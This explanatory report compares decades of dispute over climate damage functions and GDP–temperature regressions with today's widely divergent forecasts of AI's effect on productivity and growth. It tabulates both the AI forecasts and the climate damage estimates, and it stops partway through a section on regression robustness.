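# What climate damage-function disputes teach about estimating AI's effect on the economy

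## What is being compared, and why compare it?

A climate damage function is a formula that turns a rise in temperature into a loss of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the goods and services a country produces for final use in a year. Economists have estimated such losses for more than thirty years. US agencies began using the estimates in regulation in 2008, when they applied them to standards for car fuel economy, air conditioners and gas ranges (Auffhammer 2018, *Quantifying Economic Damages from Climate Change*). The estimates still have not settled, and have changed widely because of differences in the shape of the curve, choices within a regression and, in one prominent case, faulty data.

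Since 2023 economists have also estimated how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to productivity and growth, and these estimates differ at least as widely as those of climate damage. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that a government setting budgets, pensions and taxes is betting on one of these forecasts whether or not it means to. Climate economics began several decades earlier, so other economists have had time to rerun the regressions, dispute the damage curves and find mistakes. Most of the AI estimates have not yet been checked in this way.

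### GDP, labour productivity and total factor productivity

GDP measures output. Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output divided by a combined measure of labour and capital, such as machines, buildings and software.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* compares firms that dig trenches. Alice's ten workers dig a mile a day by hand. Bob's two workers also dig a mile a day, using an excavator that costs as much as eight more employees. Bob's labour productivity is five times Alice's, but their total factor productivity (TFP) is equal because both dig a mile with the same total inputs. Carlos has two workers and the same excavator, but his firm digs a mile and a half a day. His TFP is higher than Bob's for reasons that are hard to measure, such as better scheduling,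 training or management.

National statistics show the same gaps. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), output in US private nonfarm business rose 2.6% in 2025, labour productivity 2.2% and TFP 0.8%. Hours worked grew 0.4%, which accounts for the difference between the first two. More capital per hour contributed 0.9 points of the growth in labour productivity, and changes in the workforce's age, education and sex make-up contributed 0.4. The rest, apart from rounding, is TFP growth. Even the output figure doesn't measure GDP growth, because the sector leaves out farms, government, nonprofit institutions and households.

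A claim that AI will add "one point a year" means little unless the reader knows what is being measured. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen forecasts, and two of them show how much the choice of measure can change the number. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expected AI to add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to US total factor productivity (TFP) growth, which is equivalent to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, assumed 1.5 extra points of productivity growth a year and projected GDP almost 30% higher after a decade, or about 2.5 extra points of growth a year. The GDP gain is larger than the assumed productivity gain because higher productivity also attracts investment.

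Differing time units also make estimates hard to compare. AI Frontiers compares a 0.71% projection by Daron Acemoglu of MIT with an 18% scenario by Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and reports a 25-fold difference. But Acemoglu's figure is a total over ten years, while Korinek's is a rate for a single year. On a yearly basis, the ratio is about 250, and that still compares a productivity gain with GDP growth. A yearly figure can also leave unclear whether the gain stops after the decade (a level effect) or the economy keeps growing faster (a growth effect).

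### How economists get their estimates

Much of the recent evidence on climate damage comes from panel regressions, which are statistical fits to data on many countries, regions or firms followed over several years. One early example, which Auffhammer worked on with two colleagues, matched the rice output of each Indian state to that state's weather, year by year. In its simplest form such a regression reads

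yᵢₜ = β·Tᵢₜ + aᵢ + cₜ + eᵢₜ

where y is the outcome for state i in year t, T is temperature, β is the effect the researcher wants and e is whatever the equation fails to explain.

The terms a and c are fixed effects, which absorb whatever is constant for one unit or common to all units in one year. In the rice example, a absorbs a state's soil, and c absorbs anything that affected every state at once, such as a jump in the price of fertiliser. The regression then estimates how the harvest changed when a state had an unusually hot or dry year. A researcher can run the same regression on firms, with AI use in place of temperature.

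A specification is the set of choices behind a regression or model, such as which variables and how many past years to include, what shape of curve to fit, and which sample to use. Small choices can reverse a result. A 1994 study of US farmland values found that warming would slightly benefit American agriculture. When other economists later limited the sample to land east of the 100th meridian, where farmers mostly do not irrigate, they found a robustly negative effect.

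Every estimate of the economic effect of warming or AI depends on a counterfactual, the path the economy would have taken without it, which nobody can observe. The average American summer temperature was 74°F between 1986 and 2005 and could reach 84°F by the end of the century if emissions stay very high. Some countries, including Pakistan and Mali, already have similar temperatures, but Auffhammer calls it a stretch to treat their economies as hotter versions of the American one. Estimates of AI's effect face the same difficulty. US labour productivity grew 2.2% in 2025, and how much of that growth was due to AI depends on how much productivity would have grown that year without it.

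An integrated assessment model combines a model of a physical or technical process with a model of economic growth. The best-known, William Nordhaus's DICE, calculates an economy's emissions, uses a simple climate model to turn them into temperatures, and uses a damage function to turn those temperatures into losses. To estimate the social cost of carbon, economists run such a model twice, adding one extra tonne of carbon dioxide the second time. The social cost of carbon is the difference in harm between the two runs, with future harm discounted (given less weight than harm today).

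Researchers in both fields have made the comparison with AI. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, subtitled *GATE* (2025), its model of AI and growth, "An Integrated Assessment Model for AI Automation". Climate economists Ye, Tol and Wang added AI to DICE in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026).

### Two chains of cause and effect

Both kinds of estimate depend on a chain, and the chains have similar shapes.

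| Link | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| First | Emissions of greenhouse gases | Capability: which tasks AI systems can do |
| Second | Temperature | Adoption: who uses the systems, and how much |
| Third | Damage, for example to crops | Savings per task: the labour or money each use saves |
| Last | GDP | GDP |

Each chain also loops back on itself. A larger economy emits more, and a larger economy can spend more on chips and research.

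The first links in the chain from climate to economic loss are the best observed. Thermometers record temperature, and climate scientists have spent, in Auffhammer's words, "billions of dollars and eons of supercomputer time" on the physical links. Research on how warming becomes economic loss has had far less, and the teams behind most of the major models have had little or no public funding. More money alone would not close the gap, however. Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues (2026) note in *When Forecasts Meet Reality*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, that regressions of growth on climate explain only a small part of why growth varies. Wars, financial crises and policy move GDP at the same time, often by much more than a hot year does.

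AI has a comparable imbalance, although capability has no unit as clean as the degree Celsius. Companies and outside testers measure what models can do, and surveys track who uses them, but the effects on the economy are much less clear. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper completed mostly in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that data-centre investment had climbed sharply and adoption had grown rapidly, though most firms used AI lightly or not at all. Effects on aggregate productivity appeared small so far, and the recent pickup in productivity probably had causes that predate the spread of generative AI. A small effect at this stage fits both a sceptic's prediction and the early stage of a large change, when most firms have hardly started.

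A forecaster can correctly predict how good AI models will be in 2030 and still be wrong about AI's effect on GDP by a factor of ten, just as a climate modeller can get the temperature right and the economic damage wrong.

### How far apart the numbers are

Cunningham's list runs from Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year to Epoch AI's 30. The forecasters in between include the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a group at the University of Pennsylvania), the IMF, the OECD, the bank Goldman Sachs, the BIS, and Korinek and Donghyun Suh.

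| Forecast | Per cent or points a year | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 | Addition to US TFP growth over ten years |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 0.15 | Addition to US productivity and GDP growth to 2035 |
| IMF, 2025 | 0.2 | Addition to productivity growth in Europe over five years |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25–0.6 | Addition to US TFP growth over ten years |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 | Addition to US labour productivity growth in the decade after wide adoption |
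| BIS, 2024 | 2.5 | Addition to GDP growth over ten years |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18 | Total GDP growth if machines can do all work within 20 years |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 30 | Total growth of world output by 2035, on the model's default settings |

The usual summary, that AI will add between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to yearly growth, is a fair rough guide, but the two largest figures are total growth rates rather than additions. World output has recently grown about 3% a year, so Epoch AI's forecast implies an addition closer to 27 points. The low forecasts are also less independent than they look. The IMF study applies Acemoglu's method to Europe, and Penn Wharton uses the same figure as Acemoglu for the share of exposed tasks that firms can automate at a profit.

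Newer work has not narrowed the range much. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Moll and Imas, two economists who describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI, think growth of 4–5% a year is a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They cite figures of 10–15% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and 30% or more from others in the industry. Estimates can differ even within a single framework. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, AI adds less than half a percentage point to US growth by 2030 in the modest scenario, while growth reaches double digits in the extreme one. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that Acemoglu and the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got very different answers from the same formula.

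For climate, the social cost of carbon gives the longest record of disagreement. Tol (2024), in *Database for the meta-analysis of the social cost of carbon (v2026.1)*, has gathered 14,884 estimates from 528 papers. The most common values lie between $50 and $75 and the mean is $411, because a long tail of very high estimates pulls it up. Those prices are per tonne of carbon. Per tonne of carbon dioxide, the unit most governments use, they shrink by a factor of 3.67, to about $14–20 and $112. (A second cluster, at $900 to $925 per tonne of carbon, comes from one 2022 estimate that many later papers repeat.)

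*Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (Moore, Drupp and colleagues, 2024) covers a narrower set of 1,823 estimates from peer-reviewed studies, with a median of $39 per tonne of carbon dioxide and a mean of $132. Reweighting the literature towards the model features and discount rates that surveyed experts preferred raised the mean to $283, with a 5–95% range from $32 to $874. Some recent damage functions imply more than $1,000, and Emmerling and colleagues stress that estimates diverge this much even though researchers use similar data and methods.

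Part of this spread comes from discounting rather than from disagreement about damage. Moore and colleagues found that discounting was the largest single source of variation, and it depends partly on an ethical choice about how much weight to give people in 2100. Growth forecasts for AI don't weigh the future against the present in this way, so the two spreads are not strictly comparable. But estimates of GDP loss alone also differ. Auffhammer reports that recent panel regressions put the loss at around 20% of world GDP by the end of the century, about ten times what most integrated assessment models gave.

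The same article shows how much a government can change the estimate by choosing different assumptions. Under President Obama, US agencies used a central value of $42 for a tonne emitted in 2020. Under President Trump, proposed rules used $1 to $7. These lower values counted only harm inside the United States, and the low end also used a much higher discount rate.

Officials have at least as much room to choose among AI forecasts as among climate damage estimates. This report explains how economists produce both kinds of estimate and which steps most affect the results. It then covers what went wrong in climate economics, how people noticed, which of those failures are already present in estimates of AI's effect, and which are likely to appear as more data come in. It also considers what a finance ministry should do in the meantime with a forecast that could be wrong by a factor of ten.

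## How did climate models turn warming into lost GDP, and what was wrong with the curve?

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, built the first version of DICE around 1990 and won the Nobel prize in economics in 2018. US agencies used DICE and two similar models, PAGE and FUND, to calculate the government's official social cost of carbon. The damage function in DICE fits on one line, so a reader can follow each step from a temperature to a sum of money.

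### The formula

In DICE-2023, the version described by Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, world output in each period is

Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

The last three terms are a standard growth model, in which A is total factor productivity, K is capital and L is labour. Λ is the share of output that the world spends on cutting emissions, and Ω is the share that it loses to warming. The damage function gives Ω:

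Ω = 0.003467 × T²

T is the rise in the average global surface temperature since 1765, in degrees Celsius. At 3°C the loss is 0.003467 × 9, or 3.1% of output, which is $3.1 trillion in a world economy of $100 trillion a year. The loss is $1.4 trillion at 2°C and $5.5 trillion at 4°C, so each degree costs more than the one before. The figure also includes some harm outside the market that researchers have put a price on, so "lost GDP" is a slightly loose name for it.

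In DICE, warming mainly lowers the level of output rather than its growth rate. Suppose that without warming the world economy would grow 2% a year for 75 years, to 4.4 times its present size. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that warming under current policies would cut output in 2100 by 4.4%. The economy would then be 4.2 times its present size, about two years of growth behind where it would have been without warming.

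In DICE, productivity grows on a schedule set outside the model, and warming doesn't slow it. Robert Pindyck of MIT thinks warming is more likely to slow growth than only to lower the level of output. He reasons in *Climate Change Policy* (2013) that the destruction of ecosystems is permanent, and that money spent on adapting to heat and floods can't go to research or new machines. Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021) make a harsher critique in *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, arguing that DICE cannot produce an economic collapse at any level of damage.

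### Where the 3.1% comes from

The traditional way to estimate damage is enumeration. A researcher picks a level of warming, often 2.5°C or 3°C, prices its effects on harvests, coasts, storms, migration and so on, allowing for the cost of adapting, and adds them up. The total, divided by GDP, gives one point on a graph of damage against warming. *A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change* (Tol, 2022) lists three other methods: regressions, asking experts (as Nordhaus did in 1994), and models that trace how a shock to one industry spreads to others. But by Keen and colleagues' count, 11 of the 18 studies cited in a 2014 survey by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, used enumeration.

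Early damage estimates were small. In 1991 Nordhaus estimated that 3°C of warming would cost the United States about 0.25% of national income, counting only the damage he could quantify. He suggested raising the figure to 1% of world income to account for the rest, an adjustment he called "purely ad hoc", and had a hunch that the true figure was no more than 2%.

DICE-2023 draws on a longer list of studies, but nearly half of its estimated GDP loss at 3°C comes from a single paper and a judgment by Barrage and Nordhaus. They start with a synthesis of published studies, which gives a loss of 1.62%. They add 1% from one study of tipping points, which are thresholds past which part of the climate system shifts into a different state. They add another 0.5% on their own judgment, for effects that the studies leave out. The total is 3.12%, and dividing it by 3² gives the coefficient of 0.003467.

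If a modeller assumes that damage rises with the square of temperature, one point fixes the whole curve. Doubling the warming quadruples the damage, so 3.1% at 3°C means 12.5% at 6°C, even though nobody has observed an economy in a world 6°C warmer. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) put what they call a "warning label" on the formula in their working paper for this reason. They calibrated it for warming of 1 to 4°C, have very little evidence beyond that, and included no sudden jump in damage at a threshold.

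### Two curves that nearly agree up to 3°C

Martin Weitzman of Harvard showed how much depends on the choice of a square. Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, began with the curve from Nordhaus's 2008 model, which he wrote as

loss = 1 − 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)²)

and added one term:

loss = 1 − 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

Weitzman got the new numbers by making the curve pass through two guessed points. He proposed that 6°C of warming would do as much harm as losing half of the world's consumption, and 12°C as much as losing 99% of it. He chose 6°C as roughly the most warming people can picture. At 11–12°C, according to a study he cites, more than half of today's population would live in places where heat and humidity would at times kill a person within about six hours. Weitzman stresses that the planet would probably take thousands of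 years to warm that much.

At 3°C the added term is only 0.008, and it raises the GDP loss from 2.1% to 2.9%. At 6°C the term is 0.91, and it raises the loss from 8% to 50%.

| Warming | Nordhaus's 2008 curve | Weitzman's curve | DICE-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1% | 1% | 1.4% |
| 3°C | 2% | 3% | 3.1% |
| 4°C | 4% | 9% | 5.5% |
| 5°C | 6% | 25% | 8.7% |
| 6°C | 8% | 50% | 12.5% |

Nobody can choose between Weitzman's two formulas by studying the economy at close to today's temperature. At 1.5°C they differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point of GDP, far too little to detect in national accounts. Economists have the same difficulty with AI, because its small effects so far are consistent with very different forecasts.

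The choice of curve matters a great deal for policy. In some models, the optimal policy cuts emissions so gradually that greenhouse gases would reach the equivalent of about 750 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Weitzman calculated that the chance of losing at least half of consumption at that level was about 0.1% with the quadratic curve and 19% with his own. He used the same temperature probabilities for both.

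Weitzman called his own curve artificial and wrote that "All damage functions are made up—especially for extreme situations." He also said that economists had fitted Nordhaus's quadratic to small amounts of warming and had never meant anyone to use it for very large ones. That is a good defence of Nordhaus, but it doesn't help a government that needs to know how much damage 5°C or 6°C of warming would do.

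### Costs left off the list

Enumeration counts only the damages that someone has priced. Barrage and Nordhaus say that the studies behind their 1.62% generally omit biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest. They add 0.5% to cover such gaps, along with uncertainty and recent research that their synthesis missed, but they do not derive that figure from estimates of each missing item.

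Using one global average temperature hides other costs. Madison Condon, a law professor at Boston University, gives the example in *Damage Functions (Or Why I Am Mad at Economists)* of a drought that ends when a storm drops a season's rain in a day. The region's average rainfall for the year may still look normal. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that their function also doesn't account for how fast the temperature changes.

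The fiercest argument has been over tipping points. In the 2013 manual for DICE, Nordhaus justified a smooth curve by citing a 2008 survey of tipping points led by the climate scientist Timothy Lenton. In a book that year, he wrote that the survey had found no critical tipping element with a time horizon under 300 years until warming reached at least 3°C. Keen and his co-authors, who include Lenton, say Nordhaus misread the survey. It listed Arctic sea ice and the Greenland ice sheet as likely to tip at between 0.5 and 2°C of warming, and warned that at least five other systems could tip unexpectedly before 2100. The 300 years was how long Greenland's ice would take to melt once melting began, so the melting could become unavoidable much sooner.

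Keen and colleagues have the better case on this point because they quote the survey directly. Their wider charge that economists neglected catastrophe needs some qualification. They themselves report that an earlier version of DICE included a possible shutdown of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation, which would cut world GDP by 25 to 30%. Nordhaus gave the shutdown a probability of only 0.6% in a scenario of 3°C by 2090, yet it made up about half of his estimated damage at that temperature. Small changes to this probability, which nobody can measure, would have changed the total substantially.

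DICE-2023 takes its extra 1% from *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (Dietz, Rising and colleagues, 2021), which combined earlier studies of eight tipping points. Keen and several co-authors also criticized that paper, saying its estimates were far too low. In *Reply to Keen et al* (2022), Dietz and colleagues agreed that their numbers were "probable underestimates", because they had left out some tipping points, some links between them and some kinds of harm. But they objected that their critics assumed the true losses were larger, when the evidence was highly uncertain. So the 1% that Barrage and Nordhaus added to DICE is probably too small, but nobody knows by how much.

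Keen and colleagues also point to physical limits, citing research that 3.8°C of warming would make Jakarta's heat and humidity permanently fatal to humans. Such findings make a loss of a few per cent of GDP hard to believe at high temperatures, but they don't provide a replacement number. An economist would still have to work out where people would go, what they would build and how much they would produce there.

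### Hot places as a guide to a hotter world

Some damage estimates compare warm places with cool ones at a single date, which economists call a cross-section. The 1994 study of US farmland values worked this way. One advantage of the method is that it captures how farmers in hot counties have adapted over generations, which a study of one hot summer would miss.

But places differ in many ways besides temperature. Cool countries have tended to be richer, partly because of history and institutions, and a researcher who cannot separate these from climate may misjudge the effect of temperature. Even a perfect comparison between two places today would describe a planet whose overall climate is stable. Weitzman notes that people live very well in places 12°C warmer than Yakutsk, in Siberia. He does not think we can infer much from this about warming the whole planet by 12°C, which would change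 regional climates and seasons in ways nobody can predict. He accepts that for small temperature changes, working through the costs item by item is probably the best economists can do.

Panel regressions control for many of the differences between places, but Pindyck points out that the available records cover fairly short periods and small changes in temperature. None covers an economy 20 or 50 years after a rise of 5°C.

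### Pindyck's charge of false precision

Pindyck's main complaint is that integrated assessment models make guesses look like measurements. He calls their damage functions "completely made up" and the models "close to useless" for policy. He argues that economic theory gives no basis for choosing the shape of a damage function, and that there are few data from which to estimate one. Modellers therefore choose parameters that match the common view, with losses of about 1 or 2% of GDP at 2°C and 2 to 4% at 3 or 4°C.

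He found that the common view came partly from the models themselves. Nordhaus had supported his 2008 damage function by citing the IPCC's estimate that 4°C of warming could cost 1 to 5% of GDP. The IPCC had taken that range from a survey of several integrated assessment models. A reader who saw that DICE matched the IPCC's range could easily mistake this for two separate pieces of evidence.

Pindyck also argued that a modeller can get almost any answer by choosing the inputs. Nordhaus's assumptions gave a social cost of carbon of about $20 or less per tonne of carbon dioxide, while the British economist Nicholas Stern's gave more than $200. Pindyck says they would have swapped conclusions if each had used the other's assumptions. Some economists proposed attaching probabilities to the uncertain parameters and running the models thousands of times. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate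 Policy*, Pindyck (2017) replied that this "would buy us nothing", because nobody knows the underlying relationships.

Barrage and Nordhaus defend simple models by arguing that no model can copy the world exactly, and that a small one can show clearly how consumption today trades off against consumption later. Their argument fairly answers the criticism that DICE is too simple, and a model with a wrong damage function can still be useful for comparing assumptions. But it doesn't address the objection that a figure such as $66 a tonne, their central estimate for 2020, looks far more certain than the inputs behind it.

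Pindyck thought governments should cut emissions as insurance against catastrophe rather than wait, using rough but plausible guesses about how likely a catastrophe is and how much it would destroy. He also saw a case for starting with a carbon tax at the government's figure, which was $21 or $33 at the time, and adjusting it later.

### Dropped minus signs

Richard Tol published a survey in 2009 that put 14 estimates of total damage on one graph and drew a curve through them. The curve showed the world gaining from warming of up to about 2°C. Five years later the same journal published Tol (2014), *Correction and Update*, in which he blamed "gremlins" for two missing minus signs. His table had listed one study's loss of 2.5% of GDP and another's loss of 0.9% as gains, though only one of these errors also appeared in the graph.

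Bob Ward of the London School of Economics (LSE), who had pressed for the changes, reported in an LSE commentary that the correction wrongly plotted two new estimates at 2.9°C and 5.4°C instead of 2.3°C and 4.8°C. When he asked the editor of a second journal for the calculations behind a related paper, the editor said he did not have them. Retraction Watch, in *Second correx for controversial paper on the financial benefits of climate change*, reported that the first journal later published a second correction.

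Tol told Retraction Watch in 2014 that the conclusions had not changed and that the difference between the old and new results was not statistically significant. He later added that new studies, rather than the corrected signs, had moved the curve. On that he seems to be right. A corrected graph from his 2013 paper, using 17 estimates, still had the formula

impact (% of income) = 3.99 × T − 1.82 × T²

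which gives a gain until about 2.2°C. The gains disappeared only when Tol expanded the original 14 estimates to 21.

That is not very reassuring, because a handful of additions could change the sign of the result. The additions also changed the curve at high warming. The 17-estimate formula gives a loss of 32% at 5.4°C, but one of the studies Tol added put the loss there at only 4.6%. He wrote that he was now less pessimistic about severe warming. But the earlier pessimism had come largely from the shape of the curve, because a quadratic that rises before it falls must then fall steeply, and Tol had extended it well beyond the original estimates, which went only a little past 3°C.

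The statistician Andrew Gelman criticized the analysis in *A whole fleet of gremlins* (2014). The apparent benefits of mild warming depended heavily on one estimate, a gain of 2.3% at 1°C, from an earlier paper by Tol himself. In 2009 Tol had written that no estimate was an obvious outlier. Typing errors had made other studies appear to show gains too, so his own did not stand out. The errors may therefore have hidden a problem in data that were typed correctly.

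Gelman's deeper objection would apply even if every number had been right. The points on the graph are outputs of different models, each implying its own damage curve, but Tol treated them as measurements of one true curve with random errors. A high point next to a low one may mean only that two modellers made different assumptions, and a line drawn between them doesn't show how damage rises with temperature.

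The mistakes also spread to the IPCC's chapter on economic impacts, on which Tol was a lead author. The draft said that moderate climate change might be beneficial. Ward wrote in HuffPost UK's *Significant Errors in Study Suggesting Global Warming is Good for the World* that the final version, published in October 2014, had dropped the claim.

### Higher estimates since 2017

In *Few and Not So Far Between* (2017), Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner tried to do the same job more carefully by removing duplicate estimates and allowing for differences in method. Barrage and Nordhaus take a loss of 9% of output at 3°C of warming as a reasonable middle value from that work, nearly three times their own figure. Using that value in DICE-2023 raises the social cost of carbon for 2020 to $124 a tonne. The standard curve gives $50 to $66, depending on which climate policies the model assumes.

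Pindyck conceded in 2013 that made-up damage functions might not matter much at 2 or 3°C of warming, because economists roughly agreed that losses there would be small, although he added that they might all be wrong. That concession is weaker now because economists no longer agree, with serious estimates of the loss at 3°C including both 3% and 9% of GDP.

Other researchers returned to estimating damages sector by sector, using newer evidence. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022) combined this approach with updated climate models and discounting, and estimated $185 a tonne, 3.6 times the US government's figure at the time. DICE-2023 gives a similar $176 when Barrage and Nordhaus apply the same 2% discount rate. They regard such agreement as support for their model. It is some support, because the two teams built their damage estimates differently, but both estimates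 could be too low if they leave out the same costs.

Nordhaus lowered his damage estimates before he raised them. Keen and colleagues list the coefficient on T² as 0.00267 in 2013, 0.00236 in 2017 and 0.00227 in 2018. The 2023 coefficient is about 50% larger than the 2018 one. By 2021, other economists had begun to treat DICE as the cautious end of the range. *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty* (2021) used the 2016 DICE curve as its low case, Howard and Sterner's curve as its middle case and one from a panel regression as its high case.

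This work has improved the estimates for about 3°C of warming much more than those for 5 or 6°C. Under current policies, DICE-2023 projects warming of 3.6°C by 2100, already close to 4°C, the upper limit of the range for which Barrage and Nordhaus fitted their curve. Beyond that limit, modellers still choose the curve's shape themselves.

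## Why do regressions of GDP on temperature disagree so much?

Many economists have tried to estimate the damage curve from historical records instead of choosing its shape. The main studies use similar data on national GDP and temperature, mostly from the 1950s or 1960s onwards, and most start from nearly the same equation. Yet their central projections for the end of the century range from a loss of about 1% of GDP to more than half.

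### What the regression measures

The usual starting point is a panel regression of growth on temperature and its square:

gᵢₜ = β₁Tᵢₜ + β₂Tᵢₜ² + aᵢ + cₜ + eᵢₜ

Here g is the growth of GDP per person in country i in year t, and T is that country's average temperature in the same year. The terms a and c are the country and year effects. With the squared term, warming can help cold countries and harm hot ones. One extra degree changes growth by β₁ + 2β₂T, which is zero when T = −β₁/(2β₂).

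*How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?* (Nath, Ramey and Klenow, 2025) reports a version in which β₁ is 0.479 and β₂ is −0.022. With these values, an extra degree raises growth by about 0.26 percentage points in a country that averages 5°C, such as Norway, and lowers it by about 0.62 points in one that averages 25°C, such as India. Growth peaks at about 11°C.

The country fixed effects remove each country's usual climate, and the year fixed effects remove the average rise in world temperature, so the regression uses only the unusual weather that remains. For example, it compares years when India was unusually hot, relative to the rest of the world, with years when it was unusually cool.

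Economists call one year's temperature and rainfall "weather" and their long-run distribution "climate". Dell, Jones and Olken (2012), in *Temperature Shocks and Economic Growth*, found that a country's temperature strays more than 1°C from its own average in about 6% of years, or about 3% after removing the changes shared worldwide. Their regression therefore estimates how economies respond to brief and mostly small departures from normal weather. A projection to 2100 applies that response to a permanent change in climate, with several degrees of warming.

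Using the effects of one hot year to estimate those of lasting heat could overstate or understate the damage. A farmer who loses a crop in one hot summer might switch crops if every summer were hot. But Dell and colleagues point out that lasting heat may harm water tables, soil and health in ways that one hot year does not.

### Poor countries or hot countries?

Dell and colleagues used data on 125 countries from 1950 to 2003. Their main regressions had no squared temperature term and estimated separate effects for rich and poor countries. In poor countries, growth was about 1.3 percentage points lower in a year that was 1°C hotter. In rich countries, they found no clear effect.

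The harm in poor countries went beyond farming: an extra degree cut the growth of agricultural output by 2.7 percentage points and of industrial output by 2.0. It also raised the chance of an irregular change of leader, such as a coup, by 4.4 percentage points, roughly doubling the usual 4.5% a year. Dell and colleagues saw political instability as one way heat might slow growth for longer than a single bad harvest would.

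Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015), in *Global Non-linear Effect of Temperature on Economic Production*, covered 166 countries from 1960 to 2010, added a squared temperature term, and gave each country its own curved time trend. They found that growth peaks at an average temperature of 13°C, so warming would also harm many rich countries. In their main projection, unchecked warming would leave world GDP 23% lower in 2100 than it would otherwise have been.

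A small change in the estimated temperature at which growth peaks can determine whether large economies gain or lose from warming, as Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021) explain in *The GDP-Temperature relationship*. The United States, Japan and China produced over 40% of world GDP in 2010, and each averaged about 14°C. If growth peaks at 13°C, all three lose from warming. If it peaks at 15.4°C, as another plausible regression estimates, all three would gain from 2°C of warming.

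A 2021 study by Kahn, Mohaddes and colleagues measured temperature against each country's own historical norm instead of a single best temperature. In their model, as Nath and colleagues describe it, growth falls when temperature departs from that norm in either direction, however hot or cold the country was to begin with. The study found that persistent departures slow growth. When Nath and colleagues added this measure to their own regression, its effect was not statistically significant.

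### Level effects and growth effects

Most of the gap between the early projections comes from compounding. Suppose an economy would grow 2% a year without warming, reaching 4.9 times its present size after 80 years. Warming could cause a one-time loss of 1% or cut growth to 1% a year, and after the first year the two cases would look almost identical. After 80 years, the one-time loss would leave the economy 1% smaller than it would have been without warming, while the slower growth would leave it about 55% smaller, at 2.2 times its present size.

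Dell and colleagues show how later years can separate them. They write output per person as

y = e^(βT) × A

where A is productivity and β is the level effect, such as the effect of heat on this year's harvest. Productivity grows at a rate g + γT, where γ is the growth effect. Taking logarithms and subtracting the previous year gives

growthₜ = g + (β + γ)Tₜ − βTₜ₋₁

Suppose one year is 1°C hotter than normal and the next year is normal again. If heat has only a level effect, lowering GDP by 1%, growth is one point below normal in the hot year and one point above normal the next, as harvests recover. If heat has only a growth effect of −1 point, growth falls in the hot year and then just returns to normal, so the country stays 1% poorer than it would have been. With a growth effect, permanent heat would leave the country another 1% behind every year.

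Adding the coefficients on this year's and last year's temperature cancels β, the effect on the level of output, and leaves γ, the effect on its growth rate. A regression that includes only this year's temperature cannot separate the two. A researcher who uses it to project growth to 2100 is assuming that any loss in a hot year is a permanent effect on growth.

When Dell and colleagues added the previous year's temperature to their regression, the estimated effect on growth in poor countries was −1.61 percentage points in the hot year and +0.51 the year after. They took the nonzero sum, −1.10, as suggestive evidence of a growth effect. Newell and colleagues took the change of sign as evidence of a level effect. Neither a pure level effect, which should reverse completely, nor a pure growth effect, which should not reverse at all, fits these numbers well. When the regression included ten past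 years of temperature and rainfall, the sum was −0.86 and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

Comparing countries also counts against permanent growth effects. Dell and colleagues note that national income is about 8.5% lower for each extra degree of average temperature. If each degree cut growth by 1.3 points every year, that gap would open in about seven years. Hot countries have been hot for far longer than that, so they must adapt or catch up in some other way. Nath and colleagues credit an earlier paper by Dell, Jones and Olken with a version of this argument.

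### Eight hundred versions of the same regression

Newell and colleagues tested how much these choices matter by running 800 regressions on the data that Burke and colleagues had used. They combined:

- five treatments of temperature (leaving it out, a straight line, a square, a cube, or a flexible curve called a spline)
- the same five treatments of rainfall
- level or growth effects, each with or without three years of lags (values from earlier years)
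- eight sets of controls for time, such as year effects for the whole world or for each region, and trends for each country.

They compared the regressions by cross-validation, which means fitting a model to part of the data and checking its predictions on the rest. In one test, they fitted each model to about 20 years of data and predicted the next five years. In another, they predicted the five years before the fitted period. In the third, they split the observations into five random groups and predicted each group from the other four. They then used a statistical procedure to discard models that predicted reliably worse than the others.

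The surviving models included level models, growth models and models with no temperature term. Burke and colleagues' preferred version failed all three tests. In the forecasting test, 63% of the 800 models were less accurate than a simple guess of average growth.

The surviving models gave very different projections for 2100. For growth models, the 95% range ran from a loss of 84% of GDP to a gain of 359%. For level models, it ran from a loss of 8.5% to a gain of 1.8%, with most estimates showing losses of about 1 to 3%. These ranges reflect both differences between models and the statistical uncertainty within each one.

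Small changes to the regression by Burke and colleagues were enough to reverse its result:

| Change to the regression | World GDP in 2100, compared with no further warming |
|---|---|
| None | −23% |
| Add the cube of temperature | −11% |
| Remove each country's own time trend | +12% |
| Use separate year effects for each region | +10% |
| Drop about 4% of the observations | −49% |

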